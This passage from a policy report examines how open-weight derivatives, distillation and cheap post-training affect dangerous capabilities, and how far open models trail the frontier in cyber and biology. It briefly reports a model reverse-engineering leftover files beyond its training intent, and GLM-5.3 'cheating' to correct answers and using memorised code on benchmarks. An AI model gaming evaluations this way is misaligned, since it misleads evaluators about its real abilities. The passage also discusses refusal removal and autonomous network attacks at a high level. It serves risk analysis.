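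Inkling also handles dangerous requests differently from its teacher, Kimi K2.5. On FORTRESS, which tests whether models refuse to help with weapons and violence, Inkling scored 78.0% and Kimi K2.5 scored 54.1%. Anthropic warns that a teacher's safeguards don't carry over to the student, and this result suggests that its weaknesses don't either. The student's behaviour depends heavily on what its developer does after distillation, which matters most when that developer has few people to work on safety.

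Someone who can already run Kimi K3.1 Pro usually gains little from a version of gpt-oss trained on Kimi's answers. The student is more useful to people who can't run such a large model, since gpt-oss-120b fits on a single high-end chip. Results from models distilled from R1 suggest that a much smaller model can keep most of its teacher's reasoning ability but loses more of the specialist knowledge, and that the losses grow quickly below about 14 billion parameters.

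## What cheap post-training adds to a released model

Small teams have spent between a few thousand and a few million dollars to make other developers' open-weight models much better at mathematics and programming. Most of the teams combined distillation with reinforcement learning. Their models improved much less on tests that depend on broad knowledge.

### Removing refusals, adding a skill and raising general ability

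Someone who modifies released weights can make the model refuse fewer requests, perform better in one field, or perform better at almost everything.

Removing a model's refusals exposes what it could already do but doesn't make it more capable. This is cheap, and Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models for this purpose. A model's test scores can still jump because it now answers questions it used to refuse, as happened with biology questions in OpenAI's fine-tuned version of gpt-oss.

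Training a model in one field makes it more capable in that field. A general improvement would be more worrying because it would also help with dangerous tasks that nobody had trained the model to do.

It can be hard to tell whether post-training gave a model a new ability or exposed one it already had. Without post-training, a base model often fails to give a usable answer even when it has the relevant knowledge. Almost any good post-training fixes this, and scores then rise in many fields at once.

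### What small teams have achieved

The cheapest impressive result comes from Weibo, a Chinese social-media company. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) describes Weibo's VibeThinker-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its post-training took 3,900 chip-hours, which cost $7,800 at $2 an hour. It scored 74.4 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, almost the same as MiniMax-M1, which has 456 billion parameters and cost $535,000 to post-train. DeepScaleR, another 1.5-billion-parameter model, scored only 31.5 after $4,500 of post-training, so the training method mattered as well as the amount spent. Weibo is a large company, but many small developers could afford a run like this.

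*VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) describes how Weibo's nine-person team repeated the approach with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. The team first trained the model on stronger models' reasoning, with several different solutions to each problem. It then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems with checkable answers. On 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the model scored 76.4, compared with 78.3 for DeepSeek V3.2, which is more than 200 times larger. LeetCode, a programming site, accepted 96.1% of the model's solutions to contest problems from the weeks before the report. These problems are unlikely to have been in the training data because they were so new.

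Prime Intellect, the start-up that ran the chips for Arcee's Trinity Large, post-trained a much bigger model, the base version of Z.AI's GLM-4.5-Air (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-3*). It has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. Prime Intellect trained it on about 217 billion tokens of examples, mostly with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1-0528, and then used reinforcement learning. Including trial runs, the work took two months on 512 H200 chips, or roughly 740,000 chip-hours. That would cost $1.5 million to $2.2 million at the prices used earlier.

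Cursor, which makes a programming tool, achieved a larger gain in one field and probably spent far more. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), it started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, continued pre-training on mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the final model's compute. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters. If Moonshot trained it on 17 trillion tokens, the number Arcee used for Trinity Large, Cursor's share was about 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost $14 million to $21 million. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had bought the company, which gives it even more money.

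The table compares INTELLECT-3 with Z.AI's post-trained version of the same base model, so it shows how much a start-up's post-training improved on a large developer's. It also compares Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5, both running in Cursor's software.

| Model | Test | Comparison model | Small team's or Cursor's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-3 | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 82.0 | 88.0 | +6.0 |
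| INTELLECT-3 | LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 61.5 | 69.3 | +7.8 |
| INTELLECT-3 | MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 73.9 | 81.9 | +8.0 |
| INTELLECT-3 | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.3 | 74.4 | +1.1 |
| INTELLECT-3 | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 13.3 | 14.6 | +1.3 |
| Composer 2 | CursorBench (Cursor's own programming tasks) | 36.0 | 61.3 | +25.3 |
| Composer 2 | Terminal-Bench (tasks on a command line) | 47.3 | 61.7 | +14.4 |
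| Composer 2 | SWE-bench Multilingual (fixing software) | 65.1 | 73.7 | +8.6 |

INTELLECT-3 also beat DeepSeek-R1-0528, whose reasoning it was trained on, by 14.6 points on AIME 2025, but scored 3.1 points lower on GPQA Diamond. Composer 2 improved most on a test that Cursor built from its own engineers' work and that uses the same software as the model's training, so the model probably improved less on other tasks.

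Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes further training on the same starting model, Kimi K2.5, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*, 85% of the compute went into Cursor's own training, and the new model scored 79.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual. If the 85% measures the same thing as the earlier percentage, Cursor nearly doubled its own compute and gained another 6 points.

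This training also had side effects. In some tasks, Cursor deleted a feature from a program and asked the model to rebuild it. The model sometimes found leftover files and reverse-engineered them to recover the missing code. Cursor hadn't set out to teach reverse engineering, which attackers also use. The company found these cases with monitoring tools that a smaller developer might not have.

Much cheaper fine-tuning can help with very narrow tasks. *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (Cersosimo, 2026) fine-tuned models of up to 3 billion parameters, using methods suited to a single modest graphics chip. The best one improved by almost 27 percentage points on 108 multiple-choice questions. But these came from a set of 1,085 questions that a program had generated from 158 basic ones, so many test questions probably closely resembled the training questions.

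AI agents can also do the post-training. *RSI-Prime* (2026) reports tests in which an agent running Z.AI's GLM-5.3 had 10 hours to train the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Base for each benchmark. The resulting models averaged 14.4 on AIME 2025, while Weibo's smaller VibeThinker-1.5B scored 74.4. The agent had little time, but Weibo's expertise probably explains part of the gap. The agent's results also varied a lot between attempts, from 26 to 53 on a writing test.

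### Whether reinforcement learning creates new ability

How far a small team can take a released model depends partly on whether reinforcement learning lets the model solve problems it previously couldn't, or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

Researchers investigate this by giving the model many tries at each problem. If it has a probability p of success on each try, the probability of at least one success in k tries is:

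1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 1% of tries has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If training raises its success rate to 50%, the model becomes far more useful, but it could already solve the problem. A rise in the number of problems it can solve in 256 tries would be evidence of new ability.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* summarises a growing sceptical literature on reinforcement learning. In these studies, the training often raises a model's average score by making it more likely to give solutions it could already produce, sometimes with less variety, so the best of many tries may hardly improve. When Cursor trained Composer 2, however, both the average result and the best of several tries kept rising.

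*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) reports similar gains in mathematics from a standard reinforcement learning method called GRPO. The table shows the share of AIME 2024 problems that two Qwen3 models solved.

| Model | One try, before training | One try, after training | 256 tries, before training | 256 tries, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.3% | 50.0% | 76.7% | 86.7% |
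| Qwen3-8B | 30.0% | 56.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |

After training, Qwen3-4B solved 80% of the problems within 8 tries, more than the original solved in 256. This counts against the sceptical view, but the test has only 30 problems, so a 10-point gain means three more problems. Luck also affects the scores, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 256 random guesses have about a 23% chance of including the right one.

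Training before reinforcement learning also affects how many problems a model can solve afterward. *InT* (2026) compares reinforcement learning on three versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct: the original, one first trained on reference solutions, and one first trained on its own corrections to its reasoning. The third improved most when given many tries at each problem.

The supply of suitable problems also matters. *Composition-RL* (2026) combined existing mathematics problems to make harder ones. Further training on these added 9.7 points on AIME 2024 and 5.2 on MMLU-Pro, and another stage with still harder combinations added 2 points overall. A team can therefore get more from problems it already has, though a higher average score doesn't show whether the model has gained a new ability.

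These results suggest that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities, but mostly in areas where it already succeeds occasionally. Weibo and Prime Intellect both filtered out problems that their models always failed, because those problems provide no successful attempts to reinforce.

The cost of this training depends on how often the model already succeeds. Prime Intellect's model made 4,096 attempts in each training step, which took about 25 minutes on 480 chips. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, each attempt cost 10 to 15 cents, including the training that followed. At that rate, each success would cost $1 to $1.50 on a problem that a model solves once in 10 attempts, and $100,000 to $150,000 on one that it solves once in a million. A small team can therefore afford to strengthen a weak ability, but usually not to build one from almost nothing. A teacher's examples, easier practice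 problems or a better starting model can raise the initial success rate.

Even if the sceptics are right, greater reliability can make a model more dangerous. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the model has to get every one right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes 12% of such tasks. At 99%, it completes 82%. Reliability matters most when a failed attempt has serious consequences or when the user can't tell which of many answers is correct.

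The dispute also affects how well a model's original developer can predict what derivatives will do. If reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable, the developer can give the model hundreds of tries at a dangerous task and treat any success as a warning. If reinforcement learning creates new abilities, a derivative might succeed at a task the original model failed on every try.

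### Gains without changing the weights

People can also get more out of a model without training it. They can use more computation on each answer, give the model better tools and agent software, or add special resources such as classified data. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call these improvements "non-model gains" in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

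Xu and colleagues improved VibeThinker-3B's results without changing its weights by using extra computation to assess the reliability of individual claims in its answers. Its score on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition, rose from 89.3 to 95.4, cutting its errors by more than half. Goemans and colleagues also cite a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting once researchers combined and refined many of its answers. Every question requires this extra computation, so the method suits someone who needs a few very good answers better than someone who needs millions.

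Changing the agent software can affect a model's score as much as expensive training does. The original Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 on SWE-bench Multilingual in Cursor's software, but its developer, Moonshot, reported 73.0. Cursor's training raised the score to 73.7, only 0.7 points above Moonshot's figure. Different test settings may explain part of the gap between the original model's two scores, and Z.AI's GLM-5 scored higher on Terminal-Bench in Cursor's software than in Z.AI's own tests. Comparing a model before and after training can therefore mislead unless both versions run in software that suits them.

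Better tools can also help in security work. Google's Big Sleep, a language model equipped with a code browser and a debugger, found a previously unknown software vulnerability in 2024. Goemans and colleagues describe it as the first language-model agent to do so. They add that most systems built on frontier models don't meaningfully extend what AI can do, though complex ones may gain more as the underlying models improve.

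Specialised data could matter even more, but its effect is harder to measure. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data sets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have. But only a few organisations hold restricted data, and outsiders can't easily test what a model trained on it could do.

Anyone who downloads the original model can get all of these gains without a derivative, and instructions for good agent software spread easily once someone publishes them. Goemans and colleagues accept that the underlying model may still be the main limit on performance. They suggest that developers ask what someone with particular resources could get out of a model in a given time, instead of looking for an absolute limit.

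### How many derivatives there are and what their developers report

By August 2025, people had shared 338,000 derivatives of Mistral's, Meta's and Alibaba's models. This count includes every version, whether or not it can do more than the original.

Post-training has since become a sizeable business, and Lambert wrote in October 2026 that an "open post-training economy is forming". Prime Intellect says it has more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualised revenue. One customer, the finance-software company Ramp, trained a 35-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect says beat Claude Opus at searching spreadsheets. Companies have little reason to publish models like this, so counts of public derivatives miss many of them.

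Knowledge of how to do post-training is spreading too. Prime Intellect published the software and training environments behind INTELLECT-3, and the same code works on one machine or on thousands of chips. By late 2025, the company's public library had more than 500 training environments, covering subjects from theorem proving to tax.

It is hard to tell how many derivatives come with safety tests. Casper and colleagues explain that open-weight models often pass through several developers in different countries, which makes their spread hard to track. Any of these developers can introduce harmful behaviour, and it may be unclear who was responsible.

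Even a well-documented derivative can lack tests for dangerous capabilities. Senghaas and colleagues describe INTELLECT-3's training in detail, but their evaluation covers only mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge. They also trained the model to repair software and to research questions on the web. Z.AI's tests of its own version couldn't show whether this training added a dangerous capability.

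Some original developers try to control derivatives through licences. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open, for example, applies its acceptable-use policy to derivatives and to the model's outputs. Lambert expects that many people will ignore the licence and that Meta will pursue only egregious violations.

### Why general ability improves less

An experiment in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) seems to show that narrow training can produce large general gains. After fine-tuning only on mathematics problems with worked reasoning, Qwen2.5-14B-Base scored 53.5% on GPQA Diamond, up from 28.6%, and 71.6% on MMLU-Pro, up from 40.9%. Its programming score more than doubled.

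The mathematics problems are unlikely to have taught the model much biology or chemistry. It probably had the knowledge already and learned to reason at length before answering. Early in training, its GPQA score fell to 12%, about half of what random guessing would achieve, which suggests that it often gave no usable answer. DeepSeek's model of the same size, trained on R1's answers across a wider range of subjects, scored 59.1%, less than 6 points above the model trained only on mathematics.

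Cheap post-training can therefore expose a lot of general ability in a base model. But large developers usually also release a finished version, and their own post-training has already exposed most of that ability. INTELLECT-3 scored only 1.1 points higher than Z.AI's finished version on GPQA Diamond and 1.3 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam. It gained more on MMLU-Pro, 8 points, but Qwen's 31-point rise shows that this test depends heavily on reasoning as well as knowledge.

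Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning fits into a small model because it reuses the same few skills, such as searching for a solution and correcting mistakes, while knowledge of many separate facts takes more parameters. This hypothesis fits the results of VibeThinker-3B, which rivals far larger models in mathematics but trails them on GPQA Diamond. It also fits the evidence that models acquire most of their knowledge in pre-training.

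A small developer can most easily improve on the original model in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as programming and parts of cybersecurity. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to laboratory biology, because a program usually can't tell whether an experiment would work.

Cursor's decisions follow this pattern. It improved Kimi K2.5 twice to get a better programming model, but chose to train its next model from scratch, with ten times as much total compute. Huxiu's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (2026) reports that Cursor wanted this model to have general abilities as well as programming skill, and that its pre-training used more than 100,000 chips.

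## Whether a model must be near the frontier to be dangerous

A model can be dangerous without being near the frontier, though people who debate whether small teams can catch up with well-funded firms tend to assume otherwise. What someone can do with a model doesn't depend on how it ranks against others. If a model can break into a hospital's network today, it can still do so after ten better models have come out, unless the hospital has improved its defences.

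### A fixed threshold and a moving frontier

A developer can fall further behind the frontier every year and still reach a dangerous level. Suppose that models become dangerous at exactly today's frontier. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, the frontier rises by about 0.55 units a year, while a developer whose compute never grows gains about 0.3. A developer that starts two years behind has 1.1 units to make up, which takes:

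1.1 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 3.7 years

By then the frontier will be about 2 units above the threshold. Although the developer's lag behind the frontier will have grown from 2 years to 3.7 years, its model will still be dangerous.

If a model can be dangerous while less capable than today's frontier models, small developers will be able to produce one sooner, and some may have done so already. This is plausible in biology. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to make biological and similar weapons. Two months later, OpenAI began treating its most capable systems as having "High" capability in biology. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that this open-weight model was about as capable overall in June 2026 as GPT-5.2.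 OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 six months earlier and also treated it as "High".

Overall ability isn't the same as ability in biology, and both companies were acting as a precaution. Still, although GLM-5.2 was half a year behind the frontier, it was roughly level with a model whose developer thought it needed extra safeguards. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested.

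The level of capability that makes a model dangerous can also change. When defenders fix flaws in their software, an attacker needs a better model to break in. How much this helps depends on the kind of harm and on how quickly other developers catch up.

### How far open-weight models trail in cybersecurity

The lag of four to seven months comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program or working out what a piece of software does. Eighteen of the tasks require only a technical background, and eight would normally require ten or more years in cybersecurity.

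AISI also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. For each open-weight model, AISI then looked for an earlier closed model that had done about as well and compared their release dates.

| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on the short tasks | Closest closed model on the simulated network |
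|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months earlier | Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months earlier | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months earlier |

In AISI's internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months. Newer open-weight models were cheaper to run than Claude Opus. A full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

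The lag is a rough measure. AISI tested only two open-weight models for this comparison, and a developer can shorten the lag by a month by launching the same model a month earlier. AISI gives less weight to its results on simulated networks because it has few of them. It can't always tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, leans towards the more general explanation that open-weight models can look very strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones.

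AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. It also warns against applying its results to other fields, so the lag of four to seven months may not hold in biology.

An open-weight model can be only a short time behind closed models and still be much less capable. Both open-weight models matched closed models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in cyber skill that AISI had ever seen. AISI couldn't predict how soon an open-weight model would make similar gains.

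### The joint test of Kimi K3

The British and American institutes examined Kimi K3 together and found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They published their results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights.

ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a version of V8 that contains it and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The model earns credit for each stage, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

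Kimi K3's 32% came entirely from the earlier stages. It did not complete a full exploit on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models completed 20 on average.

On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four public closed models had done so before, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of their ten attempts.

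The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They also rated it "significantly below" the leading models, so a model can be far behind the frontier and still do something dangerous.

An attacker may not need a reliable model. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Even at the $85 a run that AISI paid for Claude Opus, ten attempts would cost $850.

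The test is too limited to show that Kimi K3 is as dangerous as this calculation suggests. With one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could easily be 1% or 40%. The simulated network had no defenders or security software, and its designers had deliberately left a route through it. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert the owner and make the next one harder.

On the other hand, the comparison with American models understates how useful Kimi K3 is to an attacker who has only public tools. To measure what the American models could do, the institutes switched off their outer safeguards, which ordinary users can't do. Kimi K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. For such an attacker, the best available model may be well below the frontier.

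### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Three weeks after the joint test, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that came much closer to the leading models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company held back the weights for two weeks of further safety work. The table compares GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score, from *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), with those of earlier models.

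| Model | Weights | Announced | ExploitBench | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | closed | April 2026 | 57.2% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | April 2026 | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | open | June 2026 | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | open | July 2026 | 32% | UK AISI / CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | open | August 2026 | 54.4% | Z.AI |

GLM-5.2's two results (21.4% and 24%) suggest that testers' settings can shift these scores by a few points, but the jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 is much larger. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

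Anthropic thought Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits made it too risky for general release. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 can also build complete exploits on its own. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.3, but CAISI separately rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's index of cyber skills and finds that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from August, those models came out before Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 may be close to Mythos Preview at building exploits without matching it across cybersecurity.

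Models have passed a fixed level one after another on CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of attacks with several dependent stages. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on it. Closed models began to solve scenarios in early 2026, and Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes Kimi K3 as the first open-weight model to solve one. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 then completed three of 13 scenarios at least once. In well under a year, open-weight models could do things that no publicly evaluated model could do before, although none of them had led the field.

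Such scores may overstate how well a model would do on software it has never seen. In a separate Irregular test of finding flaws planted in open-source code, GLM-5.3 drew on code it had memorised in about 80% of the successful runs that researchers examined. Kimi K3 completed no tasks in Irregular's hardest test, which involves research on real targets.

Moonshot tried to limit the hacking skills of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing cyber-related material from its training data and practice environments while keeping general programming. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, but the released model still did far better than Kimi K3,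 which solved 33.3%. General programming skill seems to carry over to hacking.

According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Kimi K3.1 Pro met that standard, since Moonshot found it weaker than the best closed models and DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%. But this standard limits only marginal risk, so it allows more hacking ability whenever another company releases a stronger model. A fixed threshold would have required Moonshot to decide how much hacking ability is too much in any open-weight model.

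### What a lower threshold means for small developers

None of these models came from a small developer. Z.AI's revenue was only $105 million in 2025, but CAISI puts its market value at $65 billion in July 2026. The tests show that a model several months behind the leading models can carry out attacks, but a small developer that trains from scratch is likely to be years behind.

A lower threshold for danger considerably shortens the time a small developer would need to reach it. With the compute Arcee used for Trinity Large, a developer would need an estimated 2.4 to 4.2 years to match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. If the threshold is instead Kimi K3's level of capability, and Moonshot pre-trained that model on 17 trillion tokens, the developer would need to match about 10²⁵ FLOP of training. That would require methods about eight times as efficient, which would take roughly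 1.2 years to develop if efficiency improves sixfold a year, or 2 years if it improves 2.8-fold. The actual time would probably be longer, because these figures leave out Kimi K3's reinforcement learning.

A small developer that modifies Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 has no wait at all, because its derivative starts with the original's abilities.

### Fraud and disinformation with small models

Some harmful uses require so little ability that models well behind the frontier can support them. In *Small models, big threats*, a position paper from the research organisation RAND, Puri (2026) argues that rules based on compute fail to cover models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, many of which run on consumer devices.

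Puri collected scores for more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard and averaged each model's results on six general tests. Puri then tracked how many parameters a model needed to reach each of several average scores. The number needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year.

The best model on the leaderboard averaged 52%, so the tenfold fall applies to a modest level of ability. Puri also accepts that some developers may have tuned their models to do well on these tests without making them more useful.

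Puri estimated the cost of harmful campaigns based on past cases, including automated posting about Brexit and an email scam that cost a company millions of dollars. Puri divided each campaign into the text, images and audio it would need, then measured the computing power required to generate them with small models. Puri repeated the calculation many times with different values for uncertain details, such as the length of posts and the quality of images.

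Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer hardware. Ten of Nvidia's older V100 chips would be enough even for the highest estimates, and someone could buy all ten second-hand for a few thousand dollars.

A rough calculation shows why the requirements are so low. The Brexit campaign involved 50,000 to 100,000 posts. If a 30-billion-parameter model wrote 100,000 posts of 50 tokens each, it would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP (2 × 30 billion parameters × 5 million tokens). Vergnes used about 5,000 times as much compute to train his hobby model.

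The simulations show that small models can produce enough material, but assume that it is good enough to work. Puri says this is "not totally proven" for models of this size. Some studies Puri cites support the assumption. In one, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group and about as persuasive as many larger models. In another, people recognised AI-generated faces only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

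A fraud or propaganda campaign needs more than good material to succeed. A fraudster has to reach victims and collect the money, and a propagandist needs accounts that platforms don't delete. Since generating text costs almost nothing, these tasks probably limit such campaigns more than the model does.

The total harm can still be large. Americans reported losing $2.9 billion to business email scams in 2023, and Puri notes that the FBI considers generative AI an important driver. But the FBI had reported $2.7 billion for 2022, when few criminals had such tools, so AI can account for only part of the total. Image abuse is a clearer case, because Kapoor and colleagues found both considerable marginal risk and documented harm.

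Fraud and disinformation probably don't justify testing every small language model for dangerous capabilities before release. They do serious damage, but mostly through many separate incidents, and banks and platforms can adapt as the incidents accumulate. A test would also reveal little, because the relevant ability is writing convincing text, which almost any useful language model can do. Withholding one more model would barely affect a criminal who can already download thousands. A basic check for a few specific abuses makes more sense for image and voice models, and even a small developer could afford it.

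Compute limits wouldn't help much either. Puri found that ordinary academic and business work, such as predicting protein structures, takes more computing power than any of the simulated campaigns. A limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would also stop that work.

### Specialised biological models

A model can be far behind in general ability but at the frontier of a narrow scientific field. The main example is biological models that learn from DNA or protein sequences. They can predict the effects of mutations or propose new sequences, but they can't hold a conversation or write software. Academic and nonprofit groups build many of them.

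Evo 2 is one of the largest biological AI models. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit in Palo Alto, developed it with Nvidia, Stanford and other universities and released it in February 2025. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the 6ND rule, training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, somewhat more than Arcee used for Trinity Large. At the prices assumed earlier, that much compute would cost $3 million to $5 million. The developers published the weights, code and training data.

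Training Evo 2 took about a forty-fifth of the 10²⁶ FLOP at which American state laws treat a model as frontier. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general one. Evo 2 was far above that threshold, but President Trump revoked the order a month before the model's release. At the same prices, a run of 10²³ FLOP costs roughly $140,000 to $210,000, which a well-funded university group could afford.

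As a precaution before release, the Arc Institute excluded from the training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. The resulting model performed poorly on such viruses. EvolutionaryScale, a start-up founded by former Meta researchers, did something similar with its protein model ESM3 in 2024. It excluded viral and other worrying sequences from the training data for the small version, which it released openly, and kept the largest version closed.

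Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is inexpensive, so small developers can do it without a large safety team. It offers less protection once the weights are public, because other people can train the model further.

In *Biology AI models are scaling rapidly* (2025), Epoch surveyed more than 360 biological AI models and found that only about 3% had any safeguards. Many of the others probably need none, because they do things like predict the shape of a known protein.

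RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 57 advanced tools more closely in their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025). They placed 13 in the category of greatest concern, and eight of those were fully open. These results are more worrying than Epoch's 3%, because the index takes into account what each tool could contribute to misuse.

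Even the tools of greatest concern don't produce a weapon. A user needs biological training to interpret the output and a laboratory to use it, so these models mainly help people who already have considerable skill. General language models are more likely to help novices, but someone could also use one to learn how to operate a specialised model.

Biological models are the strongest evidence that developers can produce dangerous capabilities without being near the general frontier. The developers of these models are small by the standards of AI laboratories, though not always poor, and can lead their field with a few million dollars of compute. The danger that current models pose is much less certain than their low cost.

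### Whether delay protects people

People who worry mainly about well-funded firms can accept all this and still argue that the lag matters. If small developers reach a dangerous capability months or years after the leaders, defenders have that time to prepare. AISI describes the lag in cybersecurity as a preparation period for defenders with access to the best closed models.

Before similar models became widely available, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during that time. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, anyone could download GLM-5.3.

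After defenders find a flaw, someone has to write, test and distribute a repair, and then every organisation that uses the software has to install it. Suppose defenders take two months to find a flaw, the software's maintainers take another month to repair it, and a typical user installs the repair three months later. The whole process takes six months, which is fast enough if open-weight models lag the frontier by seven months, but not if they lag by four.

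The last stage matters most, because publishing a repair can show attackers where the flaw was. ExploitBench measures something close to this danger. According to CAISI, the benchmark gives each model the flawed software and the repair, and the model has to build an attack. A model that does well could threaten anyone who hasn't installed an update, even if it can't find flaws itself. Some hospitals, factories and local governments run old systems they rarely update, so a few months' delay does little to protect them.

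Defenders had also missed many vulnerabilities. Before releasing GLM-5.3's weights, Z.AI and its partners used the model to identify 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, more than 1,000 of them of medium or high risk. Some had gone unnoticed for years. Z.AI's two-week postponement gave people more time to repair them, but it lengthened a head start of about five months by only a tenth.

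Moonshot argues that open-weight models also help organisations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention. This is also a fair point about delay, because a small charity or hospital is unlikely to get early access to a restricted model like Mythos Preview. It may start preparing only when a capable model becomes public, which is also when attackers can start using that model.

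Delay protects people less against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. Software makers can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but Puri points out that it may be much easier to use AI to design a biological weapon than to produce a vaccine and distribute it to a whole population. The useful preparations are mostly physical, such as controlling access to dangerous materials, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. These take years and need government money. A lag of three years gives no more protection than a lag of three months if nobody starts these preparations when the leading models first become dangerous.

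## How much the answer decides about the testing gap

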